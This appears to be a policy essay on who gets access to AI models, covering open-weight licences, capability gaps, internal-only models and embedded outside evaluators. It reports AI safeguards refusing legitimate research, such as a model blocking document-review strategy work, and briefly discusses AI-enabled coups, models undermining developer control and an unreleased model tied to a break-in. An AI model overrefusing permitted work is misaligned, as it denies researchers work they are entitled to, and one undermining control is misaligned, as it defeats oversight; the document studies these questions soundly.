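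The AI Frontiers article accepts that governments could require outside evaluations and a documented decision before release, which is close to Amodei's proposal. The remaining disagreement is over inconclusive tests. The article's rule would let the developer publish. Amodei leaves the question open, but a cautious regulator would probably tell the developer to wait.

### Licences with a size threshold

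Some licences let companies download a model but not sell it. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 free of charge for most commercial uses. Under the licence in Meta's repository, however, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to request permission, which Meta could grant or refuse "in its sole discretion". Fortune (2023) described this as a move to lock out rivals and mentioned TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The threshold applied only to user numbers in that month, so a start-up that passed 700 million users a year later would have kept its rights.

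Llama 2's licence also barred everyone, including students, from using its output to improve other language models. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* kept the 700 million threshold. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that Meta and Google have since switched to Apache 2.0, a standard licence without such limits, while the leading Chinese developers have adopted stricter terms.

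The newer Chinese licences focus on hosts, companies that run a model and sell access to it. A host that earns more than $20 million in any 12 months, including its affiliates' revenue, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using Kimi K3 commercially. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must also display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Z.ai set the threshold for GLM-5.3 at $10 billion, and hosts above it must pass "Z.AI's security review" before any commercial use. Z.ai may reasonably determine the review's scope and method.

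| Licence | Who needs permission | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users just before release | A licence that Meta may refuse |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hosts with over $20 million in revenue in any 12 months | An agreement with Moonshot |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hosts with over $10 billion in revenue in any 12 months | To pass Z.ai's security review |

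Moonshot's threshold applies to almost everyone who sells access to models. Graham and Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, call it "comically low" and expect Moonshot to collect a share of the hosts' revenue. They think it reasonable for a company with enormous training costs to want some of the money others make from its model. Z.ai's rule is much closer to a restriction on rich companies. It would cover Anthropic, for example, which sells access to its own models and had annualised sales of more than $65 billion in August, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. noze's *GLM-5.3* concludes that the licence works like the permissive MIT licence for a company of ordinary size. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash is under the MIT licence itself, so even the largest companies can use it freely.

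Neither licence does much to stop a very large company from using the model for its own research. Moonshot exempts internal use, defined as use that doesn't make the model, its outputs or its underlying capabilities available to others. Google could therefore use Kimi K3 to work on its training code without asking Moonshot. If Google then sold a model trained on Kimi's answers, Moonshot could argue that Google had made Kimi's capabilities available to others, but Moonshot would first have to discover how the model was trained. Z.ai's rule seems stricter, because the exceptions that noze lists don't include internal use, but Z.ai would find it just as hard to see what a company does on its own chips.

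Large hosts can also partly avoid both rules, because the licences don't cover companies that only pass requests to a model hosted by another company. Amazon could send its customers' requests for GLM-5.3 to a smaller host and skip the review. The smaller host would still gain some business, and most access rules do less than that for small companies.

The licences create some difficulties for honest users, and they don't deter criminals, who ignore them. Brand and Lambert note that the English text of Z.ai's licence doesn't define "affiliates", so a start-up with a giant investor may not know whether it needs a review. A host that needs Z.ai's approval also faces the kind of discretion that American start-ups complain about at home.

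### The gap and China's reported plans

How much openness matters depends on how good the open models are. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best ones trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured a longer gap for hacking than Epoch's general one. The newest figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days open models take to reach scores the frontier has already achieved.

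| Measurement | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---:|
| CAISI, tested in April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Average for the best open models | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 177 days |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests and models. When the frontier moves quickly, even a short delay can mean a large gap in ability. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on a broad index on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. It also reported that shortages of chips and tighter defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months. AISI sees the lag in hacking ability as useful because it gives defenders with access to closed models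 time to prepare.

China may restrict foreign access to its most advanced AI models, including open ones. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* discusses a Reuters report that the Ministry of Commerce led meetings about such limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials had not decided the scope, which might cover only future models, and Reuters' sources didn't know when or whether the limits would take effect.

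Such a rule couldn't remove weights that people already have, but it would stop them from getting newer ones. By Raschka's measure, researchers would have to fall back on Amazon's Ergo, which is 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open weights therefore protect researchers much better against losing a particular model than against falling behind.

### Who can use weights that anyone can download

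Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill 20 chips, and running the model takes more memory. At $3 per chip per hour, 20 chips cost $60 an hour, or $43,200 for 30 days. The typical academic in the 2024 hardware survey could use about four chips. Compressed to four bits each, GLM-5.3-Flash's 321 billion weights take up about 160 gigabytes and fit on three H100s, though compression usually makes a model slightly worse.

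Researchers without chips can pay a host to run an open-weight model for them. According to Cloutier and colleagues, one independent host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. These researchers still depend on somebody else's servers, but if the host raises its price or closes their account, another can offer the same model. Anthropic's customers have no comparable choice, since every supplier of Claude needs Anthropic's permission. Researchers who want to study a model's internals still need access to chips if the host sells only the model's outputs.

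Frontier models still come from only a few rich companies, as the AI Frontiers article acknowledges. It adds that only firms with other profitable businesses may be willing to give such models away, perhaps only for a time. Companies also change their minds about openness. In 2025 Meta delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep its most advanced ones closed.

Mid-sized companies probably gain the most from open weights. They have enough chips to run a large model and train it further, but not to build one from nothing. GLM-5.3 shows how much further training can improve an existing base model, and an American start-up or a national laboratory could do similar work on Z.ai's weights. The largest labs could too, with far more chips, but they already have better models to start from. Open weights would therefore spread power from perhaps half a dozen companies to several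 hundred organisations, but would do much less for individuals. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year, so a student working at home gets much the same abilities, but later.

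## Proposals to give outside researchers the labs' best models

Open weights let anyone study a model some months behind the frontier, but not the models that Anthropic and OpenAI keep for their own staff. By late 2026, some of those were far more capable than any model on sale. Several proposals would give selected outsiders access to them, which both companies have begun to grant to a few evaluators.

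### The gap between internal and public models

On 24 November 2026, Axios published a report based on accounts from more than two dozen people who knew about discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relays Axios's account that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, while mathematicians elsewhere had only weaker models to work with.

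Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions a compromise in which the companies would offer their strongest models only through applications for business, science and mathematics. This might help university mathematicians, but it probably would not help researchers studying how a model behaves when it is trying to deceive someone, because the application would hide most of what they need to see.

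Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. For example, Axios linked the July break-in at Hugging Face to an unreleased model. A model can harm outsiders even when none of them has had a chance to examine it.

Companies may also have a commercial reason to keep their best models to themselves. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a company far ahead of its rivals can sell access at a high markup, but that competition pushes the price down once several companies are nearly level. Most of the profit then goes to whoever builds the best products with the models. A company with a narrow lead might therefore do best by building products with its top model while competitors have to use older ones. For example, an accounting software firm that now pays for Claude could have to compete with an Anthropic accounting program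 written by a better Claude.

Companies are unlikely to stop selling access to their models entirely any time soon, because they would lose the API revenue. OpenAI's Sam Altman rejected the idea, saying he wanted to put the technology "in everyone's hands". But a company could get part of the advantage by using each model privately for a few months before selling it.

The forum post *Model access for third parties* predicts that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. It illustrates the effect of this delay with a forecast in which the best model makes software research 2.8 times as fast in June 2028 and 84 times as fast in February 2029. Someone with a model three months older would work about twice as fast as without AI on the first date, and nine times as fast on the second. With the same delay, insiders would go from working 1.4 times as fast as outsiders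 to working nine times as fast. The post notes that these figures probably exaggerate the gap, because many outsiders work on subjects where AI helps less than it does in software. The forecast is also very speculative.

### Exclusive access as a route to power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain how a few people with sole use of the best models might seize power. Anyone who tries this today needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry out decrees and technicians to keep the networks running, and any of them can refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do much of their work, so their refusal would matter less.

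Exclusive access makes this worse because nobody else would have comparable help noticing or resisting the plot. Davidson and colleagues worry about abilities such as hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategic planning. A leading company could also use its model to speed up its own research and widen its lead. Its executives might then cite security to justify restricting the newest model to a handful of staff, so that even most employees wouldn't know what it was doing.

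In late 2026 no company seems nearly far enough ahead for this, though that could change if AI speeds up research much more. Competition between companies would help little if the plotters were government officials with access to every company's internal models.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, which could keep watch on one another. For instance, a legislature that oversees a defence ministry might need a model as good as the ministry's to check what the ministry's software does. They prefer this to releasing everything to the public, which would end exclusive access but give criminals the same capabilities.

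### Giving outside safety researchers nearly the access employees have

*Model access for third parties* makes the most direct proposal, which is to let safety researchers outside the labs use the best internal models for their own work, with roughly the freedom that employees have. The post's candidates include evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, forecasters, grant-makers, academic laboratories, people working on defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and perhaps some government bodies. It leaves out the general public and competing labs.

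The labs would charge these groups only what the models cost to run. According to the post, philanthropists could spend billions of dollars on AI labour this way, and good access might be worth more than having ten times as many staff. One reply adds a reason for the labs' own safety researchers to support the plan. Only one company can be in the lead when safety work matters most, so most of these researchers will probably be working outside the leading company at that point.

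Restrictions were already hindering research when the discussion took place. One researcher reported that cybersecurity safeguards were a huge problem for work on controlling AI systems, even with Opus 4.8. A researcher at Forethought found that Fable 5 often blocked strategy research that involved only reviewing documents. Apollo had no version of Fable 5 without the AI development classifier. Security professionals could apply for looser safeguards, but nobody in the discussion knew of an equivalent for people who study AI.

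Giving outsiders access would raise the risk of leaks and misuse. The same reply suggests that the risk would grow little if, for example, one outsider had access for every five employees, but that depends on how secure the outsiders' workplaces are. At a hypothetical lab where 5,000 employees use an internal model and each has a 0.01% chance a year of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39%. Adding 1,000 equally careful outsiders raises it to 45%, or to 78% if less secure computers make each outsider ten times as likely as an employee to cause a leak. In 2026, attackers stole a key to some public models from METR and later probed its systems, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A university department would probably be easier to attack than METR.

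Outsiders can avoid much of this danger by working on the company's own machines, or through an API that never gives them the weights. The harder problem is who chooses the outsiders. The post defines them partly as people "trying to make the future go well", and a company that applied this test could easily favour people who agree with it. Those chosen would also have access to lose if they criticised the company. When someone asked whether METR had Fable 5 without the AI development limit, a METR employee said the organisation had made no public statement about its access. Another participant defended such silence, arguing that labs might grant less special access if each grant led other groups to ask for the same.

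The post's list includes academic laboratories, so a generous version of the proposal would help universities. But the post also says that giving access to three to five organisations might capture most of the benefit. A company that wanted to limit its risk would probably start with that small group, which would leave a sociologist studying how chatbots affect voters still using the public model.

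### Opening internal models to competitors

Another proposal, internal model transparency, would require any lab that uses a model internally to offer it to researchers at other labs. Unlike Howard's rule, it would let the leading lab keep using its own best model.

The proposal is meant to make AI that speeds up AI research less valuable to the company that builds it. If Anthropic has a superb internal coding model, it can use that model to catch up with Google DeepMind in science. Under the proposal, DeepMind could use the same model and combine it with its own scientific data, which it would not have to share. Each lab would then have a reason to let another company pay to develop the best coding model and to spend its own money on something competitors couldn't use.

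A hypothetical company is considering a coding model that would cost $1 billion to develop. It expects to earn $800 million by selling access and to gain $500 million from getting ahead of its rivals in research. The total of $1.3 billion exceeds the cost, so it builds the model. If it has to share the model from the first day, most of the $500 million disappears and the project loses money. But if it could earn $1.2 billion from sales, it would build the model anyway. Coding models are among the labs' most profitable products, so the proposal might change fewer decisions than its supporters hope.

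The proposal could also speed up AI development at first, because rivals would progress faster with the leader's best model, as in the earlier example of a three-month lead. Companies that had fallen behind could compete again, and governments that wanted a slowdown would have more companies to persuade. Free-riding might slow progress at the frontier later, once the labs cut their spending, but nobody knows how long that would take or whether it would offset the early speedup. The proposal is therefore risky for anyone mainly worried about speed, but more promising for anyone who fears that one company will pull away from the rest.

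Enforcement would also be difficult. A lab could give competitors a slightly weakened version, charge them an absurdly high price, or claim that a model used by 20 engineers was still being tested. The rule would also let competitors distill an unreleased model by training on its answers. A law that covered only American companies would let Chinese labs keep their models secret.

Competing labs have skilled safety teams, which might find faults in an internal model that its developer had missed. Some versions of the proposal would include evaluators such as METR for the same reason. Universities would get nothing directly. The proposal would mainly benefit perhaps half a dozen companies that already have tens of thousands of chips.

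### Published procedures for access decisions

Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, ask only that each frontier company publish a "responsible access policy" explaining how it decides who gets a model. They don't say who should get one.

The company would first list the ways of using a model, such as chatting with it, training it further through an API, inspecting its weights or changing them, and sort users into groups, such as the public, research organisations and government testers. For each combination of use and group, it would test what the model can do and estimate the risks and benefits. It would then commit in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing that access. For example, it might let a government institute examine the weights, let trusted researchers train the model further on the company's servers,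 and let everyone else chat with it.

Kembery and Reed found in 2024 that most decisions about model access were improvised and opaque. OpenAI's safety framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. Anthropic's October 2026 rules for security firms come much closer to what Kembery and Reed wanted.

These assessments could take considerable work. Five kinds of access and four groups of users make 20 combinations, so a company that trains a new model every three months would have to assess 80 a year. Kembery and Reed admit that it will be hard to estimate what different malicious users could do, and that agents may change the risks of a kind of access that seemed harmless. Withdrawing access can also ruin a project that depends on it.

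A published procedure doesn't oblige a company to share its models. Anthropic could announce that no university will ever use an internal model, and then follow that rule. Kembery and Reed also warn that a policy that exists mainly on paper might weaken support for legislation without improving decisions. Still, clear rules probably help universities more than either of the other proposals. A university laboratory with no contacts at the company could find out what it needs to qualify, and cite the rule if the company turned it away.

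### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026, both companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. It wants evaluators to see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

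Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can object publicly to redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

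Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its models' design from the evaluators because they may also work for other companies. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to the evaluators as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks. METR's other researchers can't see the evaluators' work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

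These terms are much better than those METR accepted a few months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. Anthropic's terms also seem to have improved late in the negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it didn't want the right to approve whole reports. The power to redact can still matter a great deal, as it did in METR's November study of Anthropic's progress.

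Anthropic compares the arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel isn't perfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator that the bank didn't choose, while Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. METR can probably risk annoying a lab, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but other evaluators may be more cautious. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent work.

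New evaluators get less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. An evaluator at the next level can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic says it will consider promoting SecureBio after the review.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they may get source code, training data and versions of a model saved at different points in its training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each has a narrow subject. METR is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

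Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest announced stay, in which a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether its models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot for which Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on every request for more access, though Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce will test at least one internal-only model but can't publish any results about it. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so someone outside OpenAI's management will know if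 that model behaves badly.

Goodfire studies how models compute their answers and will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. He relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

| Arrangement | What outsiders may use | What they may publish | What the company can refuse |
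|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk assessors do | Findings on risks, incidents and practices | Access to model design; passages in agreed categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves | Publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records, for four months | Two reports | Confidential passages; confirmation of what staff say |
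| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Results on released models | Team members, further access, confidential passages |
| Scientists with Claude seats | Models already on sale | No special limits announced | Applicants who don't qualify |

Altman had promised assessors "employee-like access" in September, but critics quickly pointed out that the access they were given fell short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation, so an employee would be unwise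 to contact Apollo with a complaint about management. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that the field has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumors out of the report, but it lets OpenAI keep out an accurate account that is embarrassing. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

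Short visits have already limited what outsiders could find. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Four months should allow much more careful work.

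OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but harder to justify when assessors find that the company broke its own safety rules, because then it protects only the company.

The evaluators mostly get the right to study internal models, while *Model access for third parties* is mainly about using them. METR's team can examine Claude to judge how dangerous it is, but nothing in the announced terms lets METR use the same model to work on a new safety method of its own, as an Anthropic employee could.

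### Subsidised access for scientists

Anthropic's 10,000 free or discounted seats reach far more people than these evaluation schemes, which admit a few small teams. Eligible laboratories can apply for seats without knowing anyone at the company, and Anthropic plans to go well beyond the first 10,000. Anthropic also gives separate credits for individual projects. Until August most of these went to biological science, but it now wants applications from other fields, including projects that need a lot of computing power.

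The maximum of $50,000 per project is generous by academic standards. It would last about 83 working days at the $600 a day that OpenAI's median researcher was using, or a week at the rate of its heaviest users. A university group can therefore do a serious project with the credits but can't work all year the way a frontier lab does.

The seats don't narrow the gap between internal and public models, because scientists get only what Anthropic already sells, and biologists and chemists get less than that. They solve the problem of price for a physicist who wants help with calculations, but do little for a computer scientist who wants to inspect the internal activity of Anthropic's newest model.

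### Legal protection for independent researchers

Researchers who have no agreement with a lab can still test its public models, but doing so is risky. To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, they have to ask it to, so they look like attackers to the provider, which may close their account halfway through the study. Researchers who get past a safeguard have probably also broken the provider's terms, and some fear a lawsuit.

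*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. Many software companies already make similar promises to people who look for security flaws and report them responsibly. Embedded evaluators don't remove the need for these promises, because a company is unlikely to embed its harshest critics, and six people from METR can't test everything that millions of users do with Claude.

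A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so the protection would need conditions. A researcher might have to report a dangerous flaw privately first, avoid harming anyone and leave working attack instructions out of the paper. The promise not to sue has little risk, since a court could examine the person's conduct afterwards. The promise about accounts is riskier, because a provider has to decide within hours whether to block someone. The provider could keep the right to suspend an account immediately but offer a quick appeal, perhaps with the researcher's university confirming that the project is real.

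Evaluators with contracts need protection too. They should always be free, as Transluce is, to disclose which version of a model they tested, what they asked for and what the company refused. A law could guarantee this for every evaluator, including those too small to bargain for it.

Legal protection would help a doctoral student as much as a famous institute, and it would place little burden on providers. But it would apply only to models that people can already access. A university group that wants to test an internal model would still need an invitation from the company that built it.
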